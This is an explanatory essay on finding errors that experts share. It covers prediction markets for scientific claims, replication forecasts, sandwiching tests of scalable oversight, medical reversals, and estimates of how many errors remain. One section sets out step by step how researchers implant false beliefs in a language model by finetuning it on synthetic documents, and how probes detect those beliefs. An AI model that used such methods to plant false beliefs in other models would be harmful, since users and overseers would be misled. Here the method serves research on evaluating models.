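In a 2025 collaboration to test two leading theories of consciousness, supporters of both agreed on what each theory predicted about the brain activity of 256 people. The results contradicted an important prediction of each theory, but neither camp gave up its theory. The experiment still produced a list of specific failed predictions, which an evaluator can use whatever the theories' supporters go on to believe.

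The method also needs experts who disagree. If every available expert accepts a claim, the evaluator can assign somebody to argue against it, but that person may not know where the claim is weak. Opponents can also share an assumption that their test does not check. For example, two physicists in 1930 who disagreed about how to count Millikan's oil drops could have agreed on every detail of a new experiment, including an incorrect value for the viscosity of air.

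## Prediction markets and other bets on what will be found

An adversarial collaboration can start only after somebody finds two experts who disagree. A prediction market doesn't require that search, because it offers money to anyone who knows that an accepted claim is false. Traders buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on the result of a later test. If a contract that pays $1 when a claim passes the test trades at 90 cents, the traders as a group give the claim roughly a 90% chance of passing.

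In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) proposed prediction markets for scientific controversies, long before *Truthful AI* listed them as a possible ground truth process. He thought academics gain more from being popular than from being right. One of his examples is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. His contemporaries still called it impossible when he died in 1930, and geologists began to take it seriously only in the 1960s. In Hanson's scheme, Wegener could have offered a bet at odds that implied a 20% chance of vindication. His opponents would have had to bet against him or leave 20% as the current estimate, which ridicule would not have changed. As evidence for the theory accumulated, Wegener or his children could have sold the bets at a profit.

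### Setting up the bet

Suppose an evaluator suspects that the contents of an opened ampule do not really stay sterile for an hour. Only a laboratory can settle this. A market on Hanson's lines would take five steps:

1. **Word the claim.** The evaluator replaces "stays sterile for an hour" with something a stranger could judge, such as "fewer than 1 in 100 ampules will show bacterial growth". Hanson suggests adding "too vague to judge" as a possible verdict.
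2. **Name the test.** The contract states which laboratory will do the work, on how many ampules, under what conditions and by what date.
3. **Create the contracts.** For every $10 that a trader pays in, a bank issues a pair of contracts. One pays $10 if the claim passes and the other pays $10 if it fails, so the bank takes no risk. A doubter keeps the second and sells the first.
4. **Subsidise trading.** A sponsor puts up money so that a doubter always has somebody to trade with.
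5. **Pay out.** The judge announces the result and the bank pays whoever holds the winning contracts.

The market can also pay for the search. In one of Hanson's invented stories, a laboratory spends $300,000 measuring the mass of a particle, buys contracts while its result is still secret, then publishes the result and sells the contracts for a gain of $400,000. Unlike a researcher applying for a grant, the laboratory does not have to persuade anyone beforehand that the question is worth asking.

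### The logarithmic market scoring rule

When almost everyone accepts a claim, a doubter may find few people to trade with. The usual remedy is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. Hanson described the standard design, the logarithmic market scoring rule, in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) and *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007).

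Let s be the number of "true" shares that the program has sold, minus the number of "false" shares. A "true" share pays 1 token if the claim passes, and its price is

p = e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1).

The sponsor chooses b, which determines how hard the price is to move. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) set b to 100. At that setting, the first trader to spend 10 tokens gets about 19 shares and moves the price from 0.50 to about 0.55.

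A trader who moves the probability of the correct answer from p to q earns b × ln(q / p) tokens, which is a loss if q is lower than p. In this made-up market, b is 100. Believers push the probability of "true" from 50% to 95%, and one dissenter then pushes it down to 20%.

| | Profit if the claim is true | Profit if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Believers | +64 | −230 |
| Dissenter | −156 | +277 |
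| Sponsor | +92 | −47 |

If the claim is false, most of the dissenter's 277 tokens come from traders who bet it was true. Siding with the majority earns much less. A trader who raised the probability of "true" from 95% to 99% would gain 4 tokens if the claim were true and lose 161 if it were false.

The sponsor's loss depends only on the opening and final prices, because each trader starts from the previous trader's price and the logarithms in between cancel. The sponsor loses the most when the correct answer ends at 100%. If that answer opened at 50%, the loss is b × ln(1 / 0.5) = b ln 2, or about 69 tokens when b is 100. With n possible answers, the sponsor can lose at most b ln n, as Osterrieder shows in the lecture slides *Day 9*.

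That limit assumes that the market opens at 50%. Believers may not bother to bet on something they consider obvious, and then the dissenter can win at most 69 tokens. The sponsor could instead open the market at 95%, which would let a dissenter win up to 100 × ln(1 / 0.05) = 300 tokens, all from the sponsor. Looking for shared errors therefore costs the sponsor more than pricing an open question. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that b should reflect how important the question is.

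### What replication markets have shown

Replications, which repeat a published study with new data, give traders a definite outcome to bet on. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran markets on 44 psychology studies that other researchers were about to repeat. They gave each participating researcher $100 to trade with and barred people from betting on replications they were running. A contract paid $1 if the new study found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Trading lasted two weeks, with 18 to 40 active traders per study.

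Of the 41 replications finished in time, 16 succeeded. The final market price was on the right side of 50% for 29 of the 41 (71%). Before trading started, Dreber and colleagues had asked the traders how likely each replication was to succeed, and the average answer was on the right side of 50% for 23 of 40 (58%).

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science*, covered 21 experiments from those two journals. Holzmeister and colleagues compare both projects with an earlier one on economics and with their own market on online experiments:

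| Studies | Replications | Average forecast | Replicated | Correlation of price with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 41 | 56% | 39% | 0.42 |
| Economics | 18 | 75% | 61% | 0.30 |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 63% | 62% | 0.84 |
| Online experiments | 26 | 59% | 54% | 0.51 |

In all four projects, the traders overestimated how many studies would replicate, though only slightly in two of them. They had some knowledge of which findings were weak, but they tended to trust published findings too much.

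The largest test came from SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) reports two groups' forecasts for 3,000 papers. One group used markets and surveys, and the other used structured discussion. Only 37 replications were available to check these forecasts against. The markets classified 73% correctly and the discussion groups 68%. Across all possible pairs of one finding that replicated and one that did not, each method gave the higher forecast to the finding that replicated about 76% of the time. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports that 151 of 274 claims held up in SCORE's wider set of replications.

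It is less clear that trading improves much on simply asking people. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports that, across four earlier projects, markets predicted 76 of 104 outcomes correctly and surveys 68 of 103. In the market on online experiments, prices and survey averages had a correlation of 0.90. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes markets that opened at a price calculated from each study's original statistics. The opening prices classified 76% of the claims correctly and the final prices 69%. Survey answers and original statistics, which cost almost nothing to obtain, were therefore about as accurate as the prices set by trading.

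The most important claims to check for shared errors are those traders were most confident in. Holzmeister and colleagues tested the 12 studies with the highest final prices, which averaged 87%, and 2 failed to replicate. That average implies between one and two failures in 12, so the traders were right about how many studies would fail but didn't know which ones. Dreber and colleagues also saw findings fail despite high prices, and suggested that the replication may have been at fault in some of these cases. That is possible, but people who believe a finding can say the same about any failed replication. An evaluator could prevent this dispute by committing to a second replication before anyone sees the results of the first.

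### BrainBench and forecasts by AI systems

Models can make the same kind of prediction. BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published in 2024, uses 200 abstracts from recent neuroscience papers. Experts rewrote each abstract to report a different but plausible result, and the test-taker picks the real one. The models averaged 81% and the 171 neuroscientists 63%. Counting only answers from the people with the most expertise on each item raised the human score to just 66%.

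TruthfulQA would reward a model for sharing the benchmark authors' false beliefs. On BrainBench, a model that shares a false expectation with every neuroscientist is marked wrong, because the accepted answer comes from an experiment. The interesting items are therefore those that both the models and the neuroscientists got wrong. Each item has only two options, so both groups gave the same wrong answer. A typical model misses 19% of the items and a typical expert misses 37%, so if their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 7% of the items, or 14 of the 200.

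Luo and colleagues found that item difficulty correlated at about 0.15 between models and people, and at about 0.75 between one model and another. This suggests that an expert is a much better check on a model than a second model is. The correlations don't explain why models and experts both miss a particular item. The field's expectation may have been wrong, or the published result may have been a fluke, but the published result is scored as correct on BrainBench either way. A replication could distinguish these explanations, so items that models and experts both miss would be good candidates for one.

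More recent tests compare forecasts with replication results. SCORE commissioned several automated systems, and Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability* that the systems failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. A public competition followed. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, none of the 10 teams in the first round, in 2025, had a better Brier score than someone would get by answering 50% for every claim. All 15 teams beat that score in the second round, and 8 of 15 did in the third.

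In that last round, 61% of the claims in the top fifth of the programs' confidence scores replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. But the claims with the highest scores replicated much less often than those scores implied. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams may have relied on earlier rounds, in which more claims had replicated. The programs were therefore least reliable about the claims they scored highest, which is where an evaluator would look for shared errors.

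AI systems do better on general questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with people who have outstanding forecasting records, though the Institute last collected those people's forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate. Cheap AI traders could price thousands of claims that human traders would ignore. But if their mistakes are as similar as the BrainBench models' were, a thousand traders may provide little more information than one.

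### Testing a random few

SCORE's forecasters predicted whether the findings of 3,000 papers would replicate, but had only 37 replications to check their forecasts against. Dreber and colleagues suggested planning for such a shortage by running markets on many studies and, after trading closes, randomly selecting a few to replicate.

One version refunds every bet on an untested claim. Suppose a share costs p, the trader thinks it has a probability π of paying 1 token if the claim is tested, and the chance of a test is r. The expected profit is then r(π − p). A trader still gains by betting honestly, but the expected profit shrinks in proportion to r. With a 1-in-10 chance of a test, an expected profit of 0.40 tokens falls to 0.04 tokens.

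Holzmeister and colleagues replicated only 26 of 41 studies, but set the payouts so that a correct share was still worth 1 token on average. They replicated the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 of the other 17 at random. They cancelled shares in the remaining 15 without a refund, and paid 8.5 tokens instead of 1 for a correct share in either of the 2 chosen at random. A correct share in any of the 17 therefore had a 2/17 chance of paying 8.5 tokens, an average of 1.

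Hanson's version, the "audit lottery", is for markets too small to pay a judge. Suppose traders have staked $10, judging costs $5, and the judge may take at most 10% of the stakes. The market bets the whole $10 on a 1-in-5 chance of $50. If the bet wins, every contract is worth five times as much, and 10% of the stakes now covers the judge's $5. If it loses, all the contracts are worthless, so no verdict is needed. Traders who dislike the extra risk can insure against it.

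Every claim must have some chance of being tested. A shared error would start with a high price. If an evaluator tested only the claims with the lowest prices, a dissenter with too little money to bring that price down would have no reason to bet against the error, because it would never be tested and the bet could never pay.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market for questions that nobody can check at all:

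1. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The final trader's probability takes the place of the truth. If it is r, a trader who moved the forecast from p to q earns an amount proportional to r ln(q / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)).
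4. The last few traders get a flat fee, because they are close enough to the end to influence the forecast that would determine their pay.

The final trader has seen everyone else's forecasts and should know the most. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. They assume that all traders start from the same background beliefs and that their pieces of evidence are independent once the truth is fixed.

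A shared error violates the second assumption. Suppose ten pharmacists each have evidence that favours the one-hour limit for ampules by 2 to 1. If their evidence is independent, together it favours the limit by 1,024 to 1. If all ten saw the same misleading slide, their combined evidence favours the limit by only 2 to 1, but their forecasts will look the same as if the evidence were independent.

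A pharmacist who has read the standard finds the forecast at 90% and moves it to 10%. Later traders, who know only the slide, move it back to 90%, and the market closes. With a multiplier of 100, she loses 176 tokens. If the market had been settled by checking the standard, she would have won 220. Someone who foresaw this would leave the forecast alone. Srinivasan and colleagues mention that the organiser could put trusted people at the end of the queue. That would solve the problem if those people read the standard, but then they would be doing ordinary adjudication.

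Reciprocal scoring is simpler. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked forecasters to predict what other forecasters would say. The hope, as *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, is that if each group expects the others to aim for accuracy, they will all converge on the most accurate answer. In a randomised test on questions with checkable answers, forecasters paid for predicting other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those paid for predicting the real outcomes, and both did better than a control group.

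That is good evidence for questions where people's errors mostly cancel out. It is much weaker for shared errors, because a forecaster who knows a claim is false, but expects the other group to give it a 95% probability, scores best by answering 95%. Prelec's truth serum at least rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, whereas reciprocal scoring rewards only accurate predictions of the other group's answer.

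There is little direct evidence about markets that settle on their own prices. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes one replication market whose organisers paid out at the final prices because the replications were running late. The prices had been right for 75% of the studies, but the traders had thought they were betting on the results of real replications. The review compares a market that has no link with real results to a bubble, in which a price is high only because people expect it to stay high.

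### Thin trading, delay and manipulation

A claim about ampules will never attract as many traders as a football match, but with a market maker, one informed person and a sponsor are enough to move the price. Hanson points out that neglected markets are good places to find bargains. The harder problem is getting the informed person to hear about the market and think it worth an afternoon, and 69 tokens may not be enough to do that.

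Delay is a bigger problem. Suppose a test will take 30 years and safe investments return 5% a year. A contract certain to pay $1 at the end is worth only 23 cents today, so the price of "false" would stay near 23 cents even if every trader knew that the claim was false. Hanson proposes letting people bet shares in an investment fund, so that the winner also collects 30 years of growth. This corrects the price, but traders still have to wait 30 years to collect. Hanson concedes that the extra return from being right may be small when spread over decades, and that someone could hold the price at the wrong level until the other side gives up. An evaluator is better off choosing claims that a laboratory can test within a year or two.

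Wording a bet precisely prevents some disputes, but traders then bet on the result of the named test rather than on the claim. The replication markets paid out based on statistical significance. When Holzmeister and colleagues instead checked whether each new result fell within the range the original study predicted, 9 of the 26 verdicts changed. They also note that a badly designed experiment can replicate perfectly, and a market would then pay the traders who bet on replication.

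People with a stake in a claim might try to move its market price by betting. Hanson imagines a food company facing evidence that peanut butter is deadly. The company can bet heavily that peanut butter is safe, but each time it moves the price, anyone who knows better, including its own employees, can easily profit by betting against it. In a small market, the amount at stake is trivial. Pushing "true" back from 20% to 95% in the earlier example would cost the company 277 tokens if the claim is false, or about $139 at the 50 cents a token that Holzmeister and colleagues paid.

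Experiments give mixed evidence on whether traders can distort market prices. In a 2006 laboratory study by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, traders with an incentive to distort prices did not make prices less accurate, because other traders expected the attempt and traded against it. In 2025 Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi reported that they had deliberately moved prices in 817 real online markets, and that the effects had faded but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders were harder to distort, but markets on obscure accepted claims would have few traders.

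### When the judge believes the claim

Suppose a panel of pharmacists, rather than a laboratory, will settle the ampule question. A trader who knows the claim is false but expects the panel to uphold it should buy "true". The price then forecasts the panel's opinion, and the market pays traders for correctly predicting an error the pharmacists share.

Hanson's main remedy for biased judges is competition between them. Anyone could open a second market on the same claim with a different judge, and a lasting gap between the two prices would show that traders expect one of the judges to be biased. For example, a contract that a panel will settle next year might trade at 90%, while one that a laboratory will settle in three years trades at 60%. An evaluator could use that gap to flag the claim as a candidate error without waiting for either verdict. Hanson also proposes appeals markets, which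 an independent group would settle much later and in which the original judges would have to bet that their verdict will be upheld. Both remedies fail if every judge learned the same error from the same source, so at least one contract should be settled by a measurement, a calculation or an original record.

In mathematics, a contract can require a machine-checked proof, which leaves the judge almost no discretion. But the contract still needs a deadline, and an error may not be found by then. A contract on whether anyone would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) by the end of 2025 would have paid people who bet against a refutation, although SETH was false. Even Ryan Williams, who thought SETH was probably false, could sensibly have bet against a refutation in any particular year.

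## Testing the search methods on errors already known

Waiting to find out which of a search method's alarms were right could take decades. Testing the method on errors already found is quicker. The tester knows which claims are false, but the people and models running the search do not. The same principle applies to forecasting experimental results that are still secret.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a test in which a model knows more about a task than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts work with the model and may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. When the non-experts think they have a reliable method, the experts grade the results. In Cotra's example, a language model has read far more medical research than any doctor, along with plenty of debunked research. The test is whether people without medical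 training can get only the good medical advice out of it.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. Some participants answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Others had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story from the QuALITY benchmark. Participants worked both alone and with a chat assistant.

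| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

Participants found an informal consistency check useful. They asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, in a fresh session, and looked for conflicting replies. But the combined vote was wrong on 19% of the 84 exam questions where its confidence reached the maximum of 99%.

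The results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one person from each group of five for doing better alone than the model did, since the design requires people who know less than the model.

The model is now obsolete, and newer experiments use harder tasks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people with little software expertise describe a program they want, a model produces it, and an expert who took no part evaluates it. The measure of success is how close the non-expert's supervision comes to an expert's.

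*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides the most suitable data for testing error searches. It contains correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, and most of the flawed ones come with notes on what is wrong. A tester can therefore check whether a searcher found the actual mistake or only suspected that there was one. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, was about as good as other leading models of the time at recognising flawed science solutions but much worse at identifying the flaw. The best models matched or beat individual experts on several of the datasets, though not on Lojban.

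The medical questions show how hard it is to build such a test. Recchia and colleagues chose 319 questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the answer key. Two clinicians answered each question, spending a median of 29 minutes, and on 97 questions neither gave the key's answer. The researchers set these aside because they couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the key were wrong. Excluding them makes the test cleaner but also removes many of the questions most likely to have a wrong key. A question stayed in if even one clinician agreed with the key, so a mistake shared by the key and that clinician would count as correct.

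Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model had got only 20% of the questions right. One clinician then agreed with the model less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). So a tester should not tell searchers how many errors to expect.

Sandwiching measures whether non-experts can get a model to give them answers that experts already know. It can't measure whether they would find an error that the experts share. If the graders were pharmacists who had learned the one-hour rule for ampules from the misleading slide, they would mark the correct answer, "use it immediately", wrong.

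### Medical practices that trials reversed

To include the experts' own mistakes, a tester can collect claims that specialists accepted in some earlier year and test whether the method picks out those that later turned out to be false. Medicine offers many examples. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 randomised trials. Of these, 1,644 tested a practice already in use, and 396 of those (24%) were "medical reversals", in which the practice turned out to be no better than an earlier or less intensive one.

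For example, national guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, although few trials had tested them in patients who had just had a stroke. In a 2009 trial of about 2,500 such patients, 10% of those wearing stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those without, and the stockings caused more adverse events. A good search in 2008 could have flagged the recommendation because so few relevant trials existed, even though the 2009 result was not yet available.

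The share of reversals varies between surveys. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals in 495 trials of established cancer practices, or 13%. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* cites a review of one general journal that found 40%. Neither figure is the error rate of medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody doubts.

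A reversal is also weaker than a refutation. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found systematic reviews, which pool evidence from many studies, confirming only 209 of the 396 reversals. The list includes regular mammograms for women in their forties. In the trial behind that entry, deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower among the women offered screening, but the margin of error ran from 34% lower to 4% higher. The trial failed to establish a benefit, but it did not show that there is none. A tester should use the 209 confirmed reversals as the false claims, and practices that trials clearly supported as the true ones.

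The way a tester chooses claims can give away which ones proved wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes this problem in tests that ask models to "predict" past events. In 2024, someone might reasonably have asked a forecaster about a company's 2025 results. If the company had since shut down, someone writing questions later would be less likely to ask about it. Similarly, an obscure medical practice may get onto a tester's list only because its reversal made the news. The tester can avoid this by drawing claims from an old textbook or guideline before looking up what happened to them.

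### Models that remember the outcome

The bigger difficulty is that a current model's training data may include the later discovery of the error. If a tester asks the model which medical practices of 1995 look doubtful, it can name hormone replacement therapy for preventing chronic disease because its training data covers the large trial that later found evidence against that use.

Telling the model to forget doesn't solve this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before 2023. The models still did much better on events that their training data covered than on later ones. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. Differences in difficulty don't explain the rest, because the advantage also appeared when models answered the same questions from late 2024. A DeepSeek model whose training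 data covered that period had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, so reading it would not have revealed the leak.

Hiding names may work better. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that a model with 20 billion parameters picked the winning side of past scientific disputes 87% of the time with the names shown and 48% with them hidden, where chance was 50%. The test covered only five disputes, and removing names can also remove useful information, but the model's success with names seems to come mostly from memory. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, designed a stricter check for cancer trials. They removed identifying content step by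 step and reversed the reported outcome to test whether a model relied on the text or its memory.

A model may also remember the old consensus instead of the outcome. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had changed its verdict. Eight models gave the outdated verdict 32–41% of the time. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time, so these rates are weaker evidence of outdated knowledge than they seem, but the models also cited reviews that were a decade old. Missing a false claim because the model learned the old view should count as a failure of the search method, but catching one because the model learned the outcome should not count as a success.

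### Scoring a test on 200 claims

Suppose a tester collects 200 claims that specialists accepted in the year 2000. Later research overturned 40 of them and upheld the other 160. A search method flags 50 of the 200 claims, including 15 of the overturned ones.

| | Overturned | Upheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 125 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

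Precision is 15 / 50 = 30%. Recall, the share of errors that the method finds, is 15 / 40 = 37.5%. The base rate of errors is 40 / 200 = 20%, so flagging 50 claims at random would catch about 10 errors on average, and 15 or more about 4% of the time. The method is probably better than chance, but not by much. Adjudicators would check 3.3 claims for each error found, instead of 5 with random flagging.

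Before crediting the method, the tester should ask its model, in a separate session, what later research found about each claim. Suppose the model knows the outcome for 60 of them:

| | Claims | Overturned | Flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the outcome | 60 | 20 | 18 | 11 | 61% | 33% |
| Model does not | 140 | 20 | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 14% |

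In this case the method did slightly worse than chance on the claims it had to work out, and its whole advantage came from memory. A method that passes this check may still have benefited from memory, since the models in the forecasting test used knowledge that never appeared in their output.

The tester should also score a simple rule on the same claims, such as flagging every practice that no randomised trial supports. If the rule finds 15 errors with 50 flags, and the more elaborate method finds no more than that with the same number of flags, the added complexity has not improved the search.

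### Models trained on older text

A model can't remember an outcome if nobody had written about it when its training text ended. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as a helicopter patented in 1935. A tester could use the same model to try out a method for finding errors, by supplying the physical constants that Raymond Birge recommended in 1929 and checking whether the method flags his value for the electron's charge, which was wrong, more readily than values that have held up.

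Keeping later text out is difficult. The model, talkie, has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the post-war division of Germany. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM with an earlier cutoff and traced two of its leaks to publications that the library had dated by their first issue. One later volume was the source of the model's information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The best version of TypewriterLM correctly described and dated only 0.1% of events after 1913, but some of this low leakage is due to poor recall, since it did the same for only 6.2% of earlier events.

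Training the model to hold a conversation can reintroduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's replies during this stage. Luo and colleagues instead limited the example answers almost entirely to words from the historical passages they were based on.

These models are also much weaker than current ones. Talkie does worse than an otherwise identical model trained on modern web pages, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closes only about half the gap. If a search with talkie fails, the cause may be talkie rather than the search method. A success would be more informative, if the tester had ruled out a leak. The medical reversals mostly date from 2003 onwards, so a better match for them would be the families of models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024 that other groups have built for financial research. The largest of these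 models has only 4 billion parameters.

Training a model only on older text doesn't remove the investigators' hindsight. An investigator who knows that continents move will ask a model trained on text up to 1930 better questions about geology than anyone would have asked in 1930. The tester should settle the prompts and procedure before seeing the claims, or give the search to people who don't know the subject.

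Recently overturned claims avoid most of these problems. A strong model whose training ended before July 2026 cannot have learned of the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture or of ETH in training. A tester can run a search method using such a model, with web search off, and check whether it flags either claim. There are few such cases, and they stop being usable with newer models whose training data includes the refutations.

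### Implanting a false belief

A tester can also create the error. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with synthetic document finetuning:

1. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).
2. A language model turned this into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages.
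3. They trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The models usually adopted the beliefs. They used them when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, not just when asked about cakes. Slocum and colleagues then told the models that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, but this only slightly weakened the beliefs. Most beliefs also survived a four-turn debate against another model. In a separate test, making a reasoning model think for longer had almost no effect. The model sometimes recalled that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

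Models were best at detecting an implanted claim when asked to find what was false in a passage that took the claim for granted. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text. This worked mainly for claims that contradict basic knowledge. The models usually found nothing wrong with plausible claims, such as a false account of how Roman concrete repairs itself. Shared errors are plausible almost by definition, so a model asked to examine its own beliefs will probably miss most of them.

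Reading the model's internal activations caught more. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, and the probes failed only on the most plausible claims, including every claim about events after the model's training data ended. However, a probe may be detecting that a claim was implanted rather than that it is false. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that the kind of training used to implant claims leaves traces in a model's activations. Mixing in more unrelated text weakens the traces but also affects the implanted belief. The right control is to implant true claims in the same way, as Slocum and colleagues did, and check that the method does not flag them.

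Training a new model for every false claim is slow. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one small model to accept any claim that appears in a marked part of its prompt. Training on 10,000 claims raised the share of answers that treated a claim as the model's own knowledge from 9% to 86%, measured on simple questions about claims the model had never seen. The model gave up these beliefs more easily when challenged than models trained separately on each claim did, so its beliefs make an easier test. But separate training damaged the models' general ability to tell real things from invented ones, which the shared model mostly kept.

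When a tester implants an error in a model, only the model has it. To imitate an error that evaluators share, the tester must also put the false claim in the answer key and in any reference works the searchers may use. Otherwise, searchers could expose a false claim about baking, for example, by checking a cake recipe online.

### From known errors to unknown ones

Every past error in such a test is one that somebody found. The errors that remain have survived the same scrutiny, so they are probably harder to find. A tester can get some idea of how much harder by grouping the past errors by how long they lasted. Suppose that 10 of the 40 overturned claims lasted no more than five years and the method found 7 of them, but it found only 8 of the 30 that lasted longer. Its recall is 70% for the first group and 27% for the second. For errors that nobody has found yet, 27% is a more realistic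 starting point than the overall 37.5%, though it may still be too high.

If false claims are rarer outside the test, the method's precision will fall too, as it does for checkers of published text. In the test, 30% of the claims were false, and the method flagged 22% of the true ones. If 1% of claims were false and the method flagged true and false claims at the same rates as in the test, only 1.7% of the claims it flagged would be false.

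The test can also understate a method's precision, because the 160 "upheld" claims are those that later research supported, and later research can be wrong. If 5 of the 35 false alarms were errors that nobody has yet discovered, the method's true precision would be 20 / 50 = 40%, and the test would have counted its most valuable findings as false alarms. The tester should therefore send some of the false alarms for adjudication, starting with those where the method gave a specific reason for doubt.

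Failure on known errors predicts how a method will do on unknown ones more reliably than success does. If a method using a strong model can't find errors that people have already found, there is little reason to expect it to find the ones they missed. If it does well, the tester can run it on claims that specialists accept today, keep a sealed and dated list of the claims it flags, and compare that list with what later research overturns. This takes years, but it prevents the model's memory and the tester's hindsight from affecting the result.

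## Estimating how many shared errors remain

An evaluator whose search finds 80 errors doesn't know whether that is most of them or a small fraction. The evaluator can estimate how many remain by comparing what two searches found, by planting errors and counting how many a search catches, or by fully checking a random sample of the answers that nobody doubts. Only the random sample can include errors that every search misses, but the checkers still have to recognise them.

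### Comparing two searches

Suppose one search finds 60 errors, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The first search found 30 of the second's 50, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the errors, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. As a formula,

total = found by first × found by second / found by both = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

The two lists contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, so about 20 remain.

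Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord. They also calculate that widely used versions of the formula often underestimate the total.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the evaluator needs to record how many errors only the first inspector found, how many only the second found, and how many both found. These counts must include only adjudicated errors, not raw alarms. If each list contained 20 extra false alarms and none were on both, the estimate would rise to 80 × 70 / 30, or about 187.

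The formula assumes that an error on one list is no more likely than any other error to be on the second list. Searches with the same blind spots violate this assumption. Suppose there are 200 errors. Half are ordinary slips, of which one search finds 60 and the other finds 50, with 30 in common. The other half are false beliefs that neither search can detect. The searches have found 80 different errors and the formula gives a total of 100, which implies that 20 remain, but 120 do.

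The estimate can be too low even if the searches find some of the false beliefs. If there are 100 slips and 100 false beliefs, and each search finds half of the slips and a tenth of the false beliefs, each list has 60 errors, about 26 of them in common, and the estimate is 138 instead of 200. If the searches concentrate on different subjects, they overlap too little and the estimate is too high. An evaluator who runs two language models over the same text should treat the result as a minimum.

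### Planting errors

If a search catches 70% of planted errors and also finds 14 real ones, the estimated number of real errors is 14 / 0.7 = 20. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

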